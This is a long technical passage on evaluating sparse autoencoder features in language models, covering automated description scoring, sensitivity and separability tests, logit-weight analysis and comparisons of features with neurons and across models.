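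Another version of the score weighted the examples by their real frequency. Typical features fire on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, so nearly all the weight went to random text where the feature was off. A description could then score well by predicting zero almost everywhere, while even a small rate of false alarms lowered the score sharply. Many features' scores fell close to zero. The weighted score therefore mostly measures false alarms in ordinary text, which the unweighted score barely reflects.

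For 13% of features and 19% of neurons, Claude, the grader, failed to mark off its final answer, so its full reasoning was used instead of the short description. The reasoning could contain more specific words than a description should, although the team found no significant difference in scores. A good score also doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned, since features from a model with shuffled weights had a higher median score.

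The team used the same descriptions to test logit weights. For each feature, they gave Claude 100 vocabulary tokens. Half were random, and half ranked roughly 10th to 60th among the tokens whose logits the feature raises most. Claude judged whether each token could plausibly come next after the feature fired. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, and the median for neurons was 53%.

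Some features may have had little chance of a high score. If a feature strongly raises only five tokens, the tokens ranked 10th to 60th are probably mostly interference, which no sensible description would predict.

A more serious problem, in the other direction, is that Claude had seen each unit's top ten raised tokens when it wrote the descriptions. The test therefore shows that one short description, based on both when a feature fires and which tokens it raises most, also covers the next fifty tokens. It doesn't show that a description of *when* a feature fires is enough to predict what it does. The comparison with neurons is still informative, because the neuron descriptions had the same advantage and did much worse.

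### Specificity by activation level in a larger model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, brought back a plot similar to the activation spectrum plot for features without a proxy. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. They examined four features in detail: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each feature, they asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text at about 1,000 activations matched the feature's description. They then plotted how often each rating occurred at each activation level, using Opus's rating in place of the proxy score.

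Opus rated all text that strongly activated the features as highly consistent with their descriptions. Ratings fell as activations weakened, but the text often still had some connection to the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature fires weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for a mechanical part. A yes-or-no proxy would count these weak activations as errors.

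Templeton and colleagues suggest that a feature may fire most strongly on central examples of a concept and weakly on related ones. They also suggest that their descriptions may have been slightly wrong, with the errors showing mainly at low activations. This second problem did not arise with Arabic script, where the definition of the context was not in doubt.

The team chose the four features because they had straightforward interpretations, which makes automated rating more reliable. They checked some of Opus's ratings by hand and found them generally sound, but gave no error rate. When they applied the rubric to randomly chosen units, they found that features were significantly more specific than neurons in the previous layer.

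A rating of this kind depends on how broad the description is. A passage about Alcatraz is at best a partial match for "the Golden Gate Bridge" but a full match for "San Francisco landmarks". Widening the description can therefore raise the score without any change in the feature. The 2023 rubric gave some protection against this by awarding points for a specific interpretation.

Templeton and colleagues had more trouble with sensitivity. They found it hard to generate unbiased text about a concept. A feature may also represent something narrower than its description, and so not fire on some text that fits the description. As a basic check, they measured feature activations on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language.

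### Testing sensitivity with generated text

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided the second problem by leaving out the description. They collected 15 short passages that activated a feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly in the sample. They gave these to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

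They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Most features scored well. But of 1,347 features that did very well on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of their new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. They describe this as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity, though 82 is only about 6% of the group.

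A score based on ten passages is noisy. If the passages were independent, a feature that fires on 70% of suitable passages would still fire on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. It would almost never fire on two or fewer, so the 23 lowest scores are much harder to explain by chance.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed human annotators a feature's real examples and one further passage. The annotators, at least one of whom was an author, didn't know where the further passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 passages that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 to be unrelated, but rated all 16 passages written for a different feature as unrelated or weakly related.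 The samples are small, but bad imitations probably don't explain most of the misses.

The human check still can't show that the feature should have fired. Two passages that look the same to a reader may differ in a way that affects the model's computation. Other features may also fire on the examples this one misses, as they do for the Arabic prefix *al-*. One known cause of such misses is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" stays off because a narrower one such as "algebra" is on.

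Larger dictionaries may make such gaps more common. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell as dictionary size grew in smaller SAEs of seven designs. So a feature from a large dictionary may have a clean activation spectrum plot because it covers only part of the concept.

These averages leave out 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% of those in the largest SAEs. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that often failed to fire on its own examples once those examples were cut to about 20 tokens. Rare features and those that need a long context are therefore mostly missing. The method also counts a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one, so it doesn't show how sensitivity changes along the spectrum.

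### Comparing activations on labelled concepts

Datasets with human labels offer another substitute for a proxy. If people have already sorted news articles into world, sports, business and science, a researcher can plot a unit's activations separately for each category. Fereidouni and colleagues did this, and then reduced each set of distributions to the separability score mentioned earlier. For a unit whose activations have distribution $f_i$ on concept $i$, with $k$ concepts in all, the score is

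$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the unit responds to every concept in the same way, mixing the distributions adds no spread and $D$ is 0. If the distributions never overlap, $D$ is 1.

Suppose a unit fires at 1 or 2 on sports and at 2 or 3 on business, with both values equally likely in each case. The mixture has an entropy of 1.5 bits and each concept's distribution has 1 bit, so $D = \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. An activation of 1 or 3 identifies the concept, while an activation of 2 does not distinguish the two, and each case occurs half the time. In general, if all the concepts are equally common, $D^2$ is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that the activation removes.

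On the news articles, units in Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.37, and those in an SAE with 65,000 features averaged 0.71. The activation of a single unit that scored 0.37 would remove about 13% of the uncertainty, and that of a unit that scored 0.71 would remove about 50%. The SAE also scored higher on the other four datasets, with the smallest gain on emotions, from 0.32 to 0.45.

Fereidouni and colleagues define the score as 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. This rule probably favours SAEs, because their features are built to fire rarely, and a feature that fires on very few of the articles could meet the condition by chance.

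The authors also compared the scores with how well one concept could be suppressed without harming the model's accuracy on the others. Across models and datasets, the correlation with separability was 0.77 for methods that reduce activations selectively. The data combine SAEs with ordinary model units, so some of this correlation may reflect the difference between those two groups.

The main limit of this score is that someone must first choose and label the concepts. A feature for fantasy games might score high on news categories if it fired only on, say, business stories about game publishers, and the score would not show what the feature detects. The score measures how well a unit separates the categories in a particular dataset, which is narrower than monosemanticity.

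### The same meaning in a different script

All of these methods can miss failures on text they don't sample. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so the words and meaning stay the same. A feature that tracks "Olympic athletes" should therefore respond equally to both scripts.

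Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B, a larger open model from Google. He selected features that fired on both a sentence's English original and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described content rather than language or form. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. He then measured how often those features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

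| Version of the sentence | Misses at layer 16 | Misses at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Late in the network, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. Karne treats this ratio as an upper bound because he had selected features that fired on the English and Russian versions. The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem. At layer 16 the miss rates were practically equal, but by layer 53 the rate was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), a difference that the labels didn't indicate.

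Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of text that were most common in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is probably rare on the web. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but he didn't test it directly. Cyrillic text also splits into about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin script. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the two versions' active features overlapped, though he checked this on whole sets of features, not on the misses.

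Karne recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired on the athlete's name but not on the last token would count as a miss. He also looked at each feature separately, but the model may have lost nothing if a more general feature fired in place of the missing one.

The labels mattered less than the title suggests. When Karne repeated the analysis without filtering features by label, the results were statistically indistinguishable, and labels from two different language models gave almost the same ratios between the scripts. He concludes that the failure probably lies in the features rather than in either labeller. A better label might at least include the feature's limit, for example "Olympic athletes, mainly in English and Russian", but only if someone had first tested the feature on other languages.

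## Reading a feature's effect on the logits from the weights

Researchers have to run text through a model to find out when a feature fires, but in a one-layer model they can estimate the feature's effect on predictions without any text, by multiplying the matrices that lead from the feature to the logits. The result is the feature's logit weights.

### Multiplying out the path

Bricken and colleagues compute the logit weights of feature $i$ as

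$$\mathbf{w}_i = \mathbf{d}_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

The calculation runs from left to right. The direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has 512 numbers, one per neuron, which give the neuron activity that one unit of the feature represents. The MLP's output matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, converts these into 128 numbers, the feature's contribution to the residual stream. The matrices $\pi$ and $L$ stand in for layer norm. Multiplying by $W_{\text{unembed}}$ then takes the dot product of the result with each token's vector.

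Layer norm needs a stand-in because it isn't linear. For a residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

$$\text{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \boldsymbol{\gamma}\odot\frac{\mathbf{x}-\mu}{\sigma}+\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ are learned and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the matrix $\pi$ can do it exactly. Dividing by $\sigma$ is not, because $\sigma$ depends on everything in the residual stream at that position. The diagonal matrix $L$ approximates this step by multiplying each of the 128 entries by a fixed amount. The term $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the same whether or not the feature is active, so it drops out.

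This approximation preserves the order of the tokens and the shape of the distribution. At any one position, $\sigma$ is a single number, so a wrong value makes all of a feature's weights too large or too small by the same factor. The weights leave out the feature's own influence on $\sigma$. A strong activation can increase $\sigma$, which shrinks the contribution of every other component.

### Setting the median to zero

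Since only differences between logits matter, the raw weights have no natural zero. Bricken and colleagues therefore shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero. Most tokens have similar weights, so the median is close to the weight of a typical token, and a few extreme weights barely change it. After the shift, a weight of +2 means that one unit of activation raises the token's logit by 2 relative to a typical token's.

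A miniature model with invented numbers shows the whole calculation. It has two neurons, a residual stream three numbers wide and four tokens. The feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron writes (5, 0, 5) into the residual stream and the second writes (0, 5, −5), so the feature writes

$$0.6\,(5,0,5) + 0.8\,(0,5,-5) = (3,4,-1)$$

The mean of these numbers is 2, and subtracting it leaves (1, 2, −3). If $L$ halves every entry, the vector that reaches the unembedding is (0.5, 1, −1.5).

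| Token | Unembedding vector | Raw weight | Shifted weight | Probability, feature off | Probability, activation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\xd8` | (1, 1, −1) | 3.0 | +2.5 | 1% | 63% |
| " the" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 49% | 21% |
| " of" | (0, 2, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 30% | 13% |
| "." | (1, 1, 1) | 0.0 | −0.5 | 20% | 3% |

At an activation of 2, the shifted weights change the logits by +5, 0, 0 and −1. The raw weights would change them by +6, +1, +1 and 0, which gives the same probabilities because every change is larger by 1. A shifted weight of zero means that the feature changes a token's logit by the same amount as the typical token's, but the token's probability can still change. For example, " the" has a shifted weight of zero, and its probability falls from 49% to 21% because `\xd8` becomes more likely and the probabilities must sum to 1.

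The result also depends on the logits that the other components give each token. Bricken and colleagues list three ways logit weights could overstate a feature's importance. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, the feature might fire only where other features make the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely, or the approximation of layer norm might be poor. They ran experiments in which they switched features off, and concluded from the results that none of these was a problem in practice.

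### The histogram of logit weights

A histogram of the logit weights looks like the activation histogram, but it counts each vocabulary token once, however common the token is. The activation histogram counts occurrences in text, so a common word can appear in it thousands of times. Bricken and colleagues left out tokens that almost never occur in the data and coloured the bars by token type, using the same contexts as before.

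For the Arabic feature A/1/3450, most of the vocabulary is in one large mode around zero. A second, much smaller mode far to the right consists of Arabic characters and tokens used to write them, including the bytes `\xd8` and `\xd9`, which often form the first half of an Arabic character. Since the feature typically fires on the last token of a character, it makes sense that it raises the logits of bytes that begin the next one.

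The Hebrew feature also has a second mode of Hebrew characters and incomplete ones, including the byte `\xd7`. The DNA feature's highest weights all belong to combinations of nucleotide letters, such as AGT and GCC, which are also separate from the bulk of the vocabulary.

The base64 feature, A/1/2357, also has a second mode of tokens that are highly specific to base64, but the gap between the modes is much less clear. The right side of the main mode contains many tokens that are neutral or lean slightly towards base64. Bricken and colleagues explain this with the token "fr", which occurs in base64 strings but is also a common abbreviation for French. The model may already give "fr" a fairly high probability for that reason, so the feature should raise it only slightly.

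A short calculation makes the explanation more precise. If features track log-likelihoods, as the 2023 team expected, the ideal boost for a token is roughly the log-likelihood ratio that the proxies use, up to a constant shared by all tokens. Suppose "fr" and "zf" each make up one in 4,000 base64 tokens. In text as a whole, suppose that "fr" makes up one token in 10,000 and "zf" one in 10 million. The ideal boost is then about 0.9 for "fr" and 7.8 for "zf", and other letter pairs fall anywhere between. (The frequencies are invented.)

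By contrast, a token that occurs only in Arabic script always has a ratio of $1/P(\text{Arabic})$, whether it is common or rare, so the ideal boost is about 6.6 for every such token. The ratio therefore predicts a clearly separate group for a script with its own characters and a gradual slope for a code that shares its letters with English. The width of a feature's second mode depends partly on the vocabulary, so a blurred boundary isn't evidence that the feature is impure.

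Most of the vocabulary lies in the central mode, which Bricken and colleagues attribute mainly to interference.

### Features as actions

Every feature in a one-layer model both responds to the input and affects the output. Bricken and colleagues call these two views of a feature "input features" and "action features".

The mathematical "the" feature, A/0/341, is easier to understand by what it predicts than by what it fires on. It fires most strongly on "the", but also on words such as "special" and "this", all of which can come before a noun phrase. The feature predicts that noun phrase, and its highest logit weights include nouns such as "denominator" and adjectives such as "latter". Its weaker activations would be errors if it only detected "the", but they are correct for predicting noun phrases.

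The action reading also distinguishes features that share an input. In A/4, one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Lists of the tokens that activate them would look almost identical. In the dictionary A/2, three of the features that fire on "the" in technical writing have clearly different weights:

| Feature | Subject of the text | Tokens it raises |
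|---|---|---|
| A/2/15021 | Machine learning | "dataset", "classifier" |
| A/2/4878 | Abstract algebra and topology | "quotient", "subgroup" |
| A/2/2609 | Gravitation and field theory | "gauge", "Lagrangian", "spacetime" |

### The two plots describe different vectors

An activation spectrum plot and a logit weight histogram carry the same feature label, but the first depends on the SAE's encoder vector and the second on its decoder vector. Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two vectors, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the vectors are clearly related, though far from interchangeable.

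A feature's encoder and decoder can point in different directions without anything being wrong. Suppose that two features have decoder directions 60 degrees apart. If the first feature's encoder pointed the same way as its decoder, it would respond at half strength when only the second feature was present. To avoid responding to the second feature, the encoder has to be at right angles to that feature's decoder, which puts it 30 degrees from its own decoder, a cosine of 0.87. If the feature overlaps with many others, its encoder may have to turn further.

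The gap varies between SAEs. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Yiting Liu and Zhi-Hong Deng measured an average cosine of about 0.8 for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers. The averages were much lower for SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. A clean activation spectrum plot therefore doesn't guarantee clean logit weights.

### Classifying features by the shape of their weights

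Nobody can inspect the histograms of hundreds of thousands of features by eye, but three statistics summarise much of their shape. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how widely a feature's weights $w$ spread around their mean $\mu$. The other two are

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\text{mean}\,(w-\mu)^3}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean}\,(w-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the right. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and rises when a few tokens lie very far from the mean.

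Kurtosis is especially good at detecting a small group of strongly affected tokens. Suppose a feature's weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, except that one token in a thousand has a weight of 10. These tokens raise the standard deviation only to 1.05 and the skewness to about 0.8, but they raise the kurtosis to 10.7. If half the weights cluster tightly around −1 and half around +1, the skewness is zero and the kurtosis is close to 1.

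Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues had already classified neurons this way in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). For each neuron, they measured the cosine similarity between its output weights and every token's unembedding vector, so the length of a token's vector had no effect. In the later layers they found many neurons that raise or lower the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. The distribution of similarities has high kurtosis for both kinds, with positive skewness for prediction neurons, which raise the logits, and negative skewness for suppression neurons, which lower them. One suppression neuron lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which usually represent years. Partition neurons raise the logits of a large share of the vocabulary and lower the rest, which gives their similarities a high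 variance.

Suppression neurons typically appear in later layers than prediction neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons had a close match in the other models that fired on similar text, and those neurons tended to have unusually high kurtosis for their layer. A neuron with a clear effect on a small set of tokens is therefore more likely to recur across models.

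Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the same statistics to SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Their SAE was trained on the residual stream, so they could multiply each decoder direction directly by the unembedding, without an MLP output matrix. Researchers call this the logit lens because it treats a vector from the middle of a model as if it were the final one.

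Most features had a roughly normal distribution with a few outliers. The outliers on the right were often related words, while those on the left usually made no sense. Other features fell into four loose classes.

| Class | Shape of the weights | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Very high kurtosis, low standard deviation | Raises one token or a few, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
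| Prediction | High skewness, moderate standard deviation | Raises a larger set, such as digits, words in capitals or verbs of one form |
| Partition | High standard deviation, low kurtosis, often two modes | Raises about half the vocabulary and lowers the rest |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Lowers a set of tokens, usually in a narrower context than a partition feature |

Partition features divide the vocabulary by whether a token begins with a space or a capital letter. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a token without an initial space usually continues the current word, so a feature that raises the logits of all such tokens is predicting that the word isn't finished. A list of top tokens can fail to show this. The purpose of feature 4467 was not obvious from its highest and lowest tokens, but when Bloom and Lin coloured its histogram by whether each token began with a space, the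 two modes separated clearly.

The classes are loosely defined. Bloom and Lin gave no exact thresholds, didn't count the features in each class, and doubted whether there is a clear boundary between suppression and partition. The names also don't mean exactly the same thing for features as they do for neurons. A suppression neuron has high kurtosis and strongly lowers the logits of a few tokens, while a suppression feature has low kurtosis and moderately lowers the logits of many.

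### Testing for a particular set of tokens

The shape of a feature's logit weight distribution isn't enough to identify the tokens the feature affects. To identify them, Bloom and Lin adapted a test that systems biologists use to check whether a known group of genes is unusually active. They called their version token set enrichment analysis.

A researcher writes down sets of tokens that a feature might affect, such as all tokens made of digits. For each feature, a program ranks the vocabulary by logit weight and goes down the list keeping a running total. In the standard form of the test, the total rises by $1/n$ at each of the set's $n$ members and falls by $1/m$ at each of the $m$ other tokens. The total climbs to 1 before falling if every member of the set outranks every other token, and stays near zero if the members are scattered evenly. The total's largest distance from zero measures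 how strongly the feature favours or disfavours the set.

Bloom and Lin ran this test on the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, using token sets that ranged from 33,135 tokens with an initial space to 216 past-tense verbs. The ten tokens that feature 89 raised most were pairs of capital letters after a space, but the enrichment score and the coloured histogram showed that it raised words in capitals generally. The feature also improved the model's predictions just before longer capitalised words, which supports the broader description.

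As with the proxies for activation, some apparent errors came from the labels. Feature 5382 had the highest score for verbs ending in "-ing", but a few tokens in the set were far to the left. The automatic tagger had mislabelled these tokens, such as "Viking", "Ring" and "String", as verbs, so it was not an error that the feature didn't raise their logits. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles because many English words are both, so the two scores were not separate discoveries.

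The test for names was even more misleading. It picked out feature 2896 because the feature favoured the 300 most common boys' names over the 300 most common girls' names. When Bloom and Lin looked closer, they found that common boys' names were not its top tokens. The feature also raised the logits of titles such as "Mr", lowered those of many words associated with women, and often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his". A high score shows only that a set ranks high compared with the rest of the vocabulary, and a description outside the list of sets may fit the feature better. Bloom and Lin calculated no significance levels and set no threshold for a meaningful score.

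Feature 18206 raises the logits of girls' names, but it also fires on those names, especially on the last piece of a name that the tokenizer has split, such as "ole" in "Carole". GPT-2 has tied embeddings, which means it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. A direction that only records that the current word is a girl's name will therefore resemble the vectors for girls' names and get high logit weights for them. The weights look like a prediction that a girl's name comes next, even if the feature's function is to pass information to later layers.

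### Deeper models

The four classes came from the middle of a 12-layer model, and the logit lens measures only a feature's direct effect on the output. Bloom and Lin did not determine how misleading this limitation might be.

The direct path should matter most near the end of a model, and the clearest examples come from there. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes features in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small that fire on sequences of numbers, dates or letters and whose highest logits belong to the next item. It also describes suppression features in layer 10 that strongly lower the logit of a token that has already appeared in the text. In both cases the effect makes sense but doesn't copy the input, so tied embeddings can't easily explain it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that prediction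 and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B, a larger model, also tend to be in the last layers.

Liu and Deng tested the idea on 100 SAEs, one for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. To classify each feature without using any text, they projected its decoder vector onto the unembedding to find the tokens whose logits it raises, and compared its encoder vector with the model's token embeddings to find the input tokens it responds to.

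A feature counted as semantic if its token list passed three tests. The top ten tokens had to be spelled similarly, their embeddings had to point in similar directions, and the weights had to be concentrated on a few of the top 100 tokens. For the decoder, the threshold for each test was the median score at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. One feature that passed in Gemma-2-9B raised the logits of "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

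In the Gemma models, the share of semantic features by decoder was high in the first layers, fell towards the middle and rose again at the end. The share by encoder followed a similar U-shape. In Llama, the share by decoder was near zero in the early layers and rose to more than 50% in the last layer, while the share by encoder started very high and became negligible after the first third of the model.

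Gemma has tied embeddings and Llama doesn't. The natural explanation is that early features in both models mainly recognise input tokens, and Gemma's shared matrix makes this look like prediction, while Llama's separate matrices don't. The Llama and Gemma SAEs also differ in dictionary size and came from different projects, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The comparison is still a good reason to distrust tidy token lists from the early layers of a model with tied embeddings.

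The overall share of semantic features is much less certain than the pattern by layer, because it depends on the pass mark. Liu and Deng repeated the count with looser and stricter marks:

| Model | Pass mark at 25th percentile | At the median | At 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% |

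These shares are averages across layers, with features judged by their decoders. A claim that a quarter of Gemma's features predict coherent sets of tokens mostly reflects the choice of the median as the pass mark. However, the order of the layers barely changed with the pass mark (rank correlations of at least 0.95).

The spelling test also makes the definition narrow. It suits a feature that raises "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". The mathematical feature from the one-layer model would do badly because "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" have little spelling in common, even though the feature's function is clear. Some features that fail the test may therefore still be prediction features.

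A language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judged whether the top five tokens of selected features had one coherent meaning. Its judgments agreed well with the classification (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample contained only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, which left out the hardest cases. Llama was given only the tokens, so it could check whether a list was coherent but not whether the model being studied used it.

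To check for real effects, Liu and Deng switched off up to 100 semantic features at each of 16 layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the text that activated each feature most strongly, they measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. For comparison, they switched off a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. The median change at a layer ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic features. In Gemma, the median for semantic features was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40.

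The later layers ran normally after each change, so the direct path's prediction often still holds to some extent after those layers have acted. But the comparison favored the semantic features. It measured the logit of the semantic feature's own top token, which the other feature had no particular reason to affect. The semantic feature was also at its peak activation, while the other one only had to be active, so matching the lengths of their decoder vectors didn't match the amounts they wrote into the residual stream. The reported figure is also the absolute size of the change, so it doesn't show how often the logit moved in the direction the weights predicted.

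The effect on the whole prediction was often small. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, switching off a semantic feature changed the next-token distribution by a median KL divergence of only 0.016, where 0 means no change. At layer 40 the median was 0.38. An unlikely token can stay unlikely even after a feature moves its logit by 1.4. This helps reconcile the results with those of Arad and colleagues, who found that turning up early features barely made their favoured tokens more probable.

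Liu and Deng also looked for functions of features that token lists can't reveal. They multiplied each decoder vector by the matrices that the next attention layer uses to compute how much each position attends to the others, and treated every feature in the dictionary as a possible target for every other. In Gemma-2-9B, an average of 54% of features would put more than 95% of their attention on ten targets in at least one attention head, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. These features were most numerous around the middle layers, where the share of semantic features in Gemma was lowest.

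Switching these features off changed the next layer's attention far more than switching off comparison features did, so many features with meaningless token lists probably have a function. The percentages are harder to interpret, because the calculation selects from the whole dictionary for each feature, while only a small fraction of the dictionary's features are active on real text. The analysis also stops at the next attention layer, so it misses features that act through an MLP or a later attention layer.

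## Scatter plots that compare two features, or a feature and a neuron

Two units can have similar histograms and still fire on different text or raise the logits of different tokens. Bricken and colleagues compared two units directly by plotting their activations against each other in one scatter plot and their logit weights in another.

### Reading the pair of plots

In the activation scatter plot, each point is a token in a sample of text, and its coordinates are the two units' activations on that token. The logit scatter plot has one point for each token in the vocabulary, and its coordinates are the two units' logit weights for that token. Colours show which tokens belong to the context according to the proxy, and a histogram along each margin shows the distribution of one unit's values.

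| Position of the points | Activation scatter plot | Logit scatter plot |
|---|---|---|
| Near the origin | Neither unit responds to these tokens | Both units treat these tokens much like a typical token |
| Top right | Both units fire strongly | Both units raise these tokens |
| Far out along one axis | Only one unit fires | Only one unit raises or lowers these tokens |

For two rarely active features, nearly all the points in the activation plot lie exactly at the origin, because the SAE's ReLU sets small values to zero. Logit weights don't pass through a ReLU and can be negative, so most tokens in the logit plot form a cloud around the origin.

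The histograms in the margins help when only one of the units is specific to the context. If the coloured points form a separate group in the vertical histogram but overlap with the main group in the horizontal one, only the unit on the vertical axis distinguishes the context.

The slope of the points means little, since two units can affect tokens in the same way but on different scales. The Pearson correlation does not depend on scale, so it is a natural summary, but it gives every vocabulary token the same weight, including those that neither unit affects much.

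### A feature against its closest neuron

A clean feature would be a less interesting discovery if the model already had a neuron that did the same thing. To check, Bricken and colleagues compared the feature with the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's over about 40 million tokens. They didn't use the neuron with the largest coefficient in the feature's decoder direction because, in earlier experiments, that method occasionally missed a similar neuron.

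For the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, this was A/neurons/489, which fires on a mixture of non-English languages. In the logit scatter plot, the feature's axis cleanly separates the Arabic tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. The neuron's weights for Arabic tokens are slightly positive on the whole, but some are negative, and many of its highest weights belong to Russian and Korean tokens.

The same neuron is the closest match for the Hebrew feature, with an activation correlation of only 0.1. For the base64 feature, the closest neuron is A/neurons/470, with a correlation of 0.18, which means that a linear prediction of the feature from the neuron would explain only about 3% of the variance. The neuron responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of URLs, and it raises the logits of filename endings more than those of base64 tokens.

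These plots rule out a single equivalent neuron, but a small group of neurons could still do what the feature does. This looks unlikely for the Arabic feature, because its direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The researchers also searched the top 20 examples for every neuron and found Arabic script in only one example. Someone who studied this model neuron by neuron would probably not notice that it handles Arabic separately.

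Neel Nanda's replication suggests that most features are spread out in this way. In his one-layer model, a single neuron explained the decoder weights well for 4% of features, and two to ten neurons did so for another 4%. The other 92% involved many neurons.

### The same feature in a second model

Researchers can compare features from models A and B by when they fire and which tokens' logits they raise, because both models can be run on the same text and have the same vocabulary. Comparing the features' directions would be meaningless, because the models started from different random weights and their neurons don't correspond. For each of the four features, Bricken and colleagues searched the dictionary B/1 for the feature whose activations correlated most highly with its own over 40,960,000 tokens.

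| Context | Feature in model A | Closest feature in model B | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
| DNA | A/1/2937 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | A/1/416 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |

The logit scatter plots are consistent with this. Arabic tokens form a cluster at the top right, well away from the central cloud, and so do DNA tokens such as AGT. The base64 cluster partly overlaps the cloud, as it does in the histogram of a single feature's weights.

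The four features are unusually good matches. Across the whole dictionary A/1, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in B/1 was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of this gap may arise because each feature had about 4,000 possible matches and each neuron had only 512.

A correlation of 0.72 can occur when two dictionaries divide the same tokens among their features differently. Suppose a feature in dictionary A is either on or off, and dictionary B has two features that are each on for a different half of its tokens. The correlation between the feature in A and either feature in B is about $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. Bricken and colleagues suggest that low correlations may come from such splitting or from real differences between the transformers.

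Later studies separated these causes by training several SAEs on the same model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared the directions of features from SAEs with different seeds. It found matches for 91.8% of features in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768. The largest SAEs also allowed twice as many features to be active at once, so size may not be the only cause of the drop. Much of the disagreement between dictionaries can therefore arise even when the model is the same.

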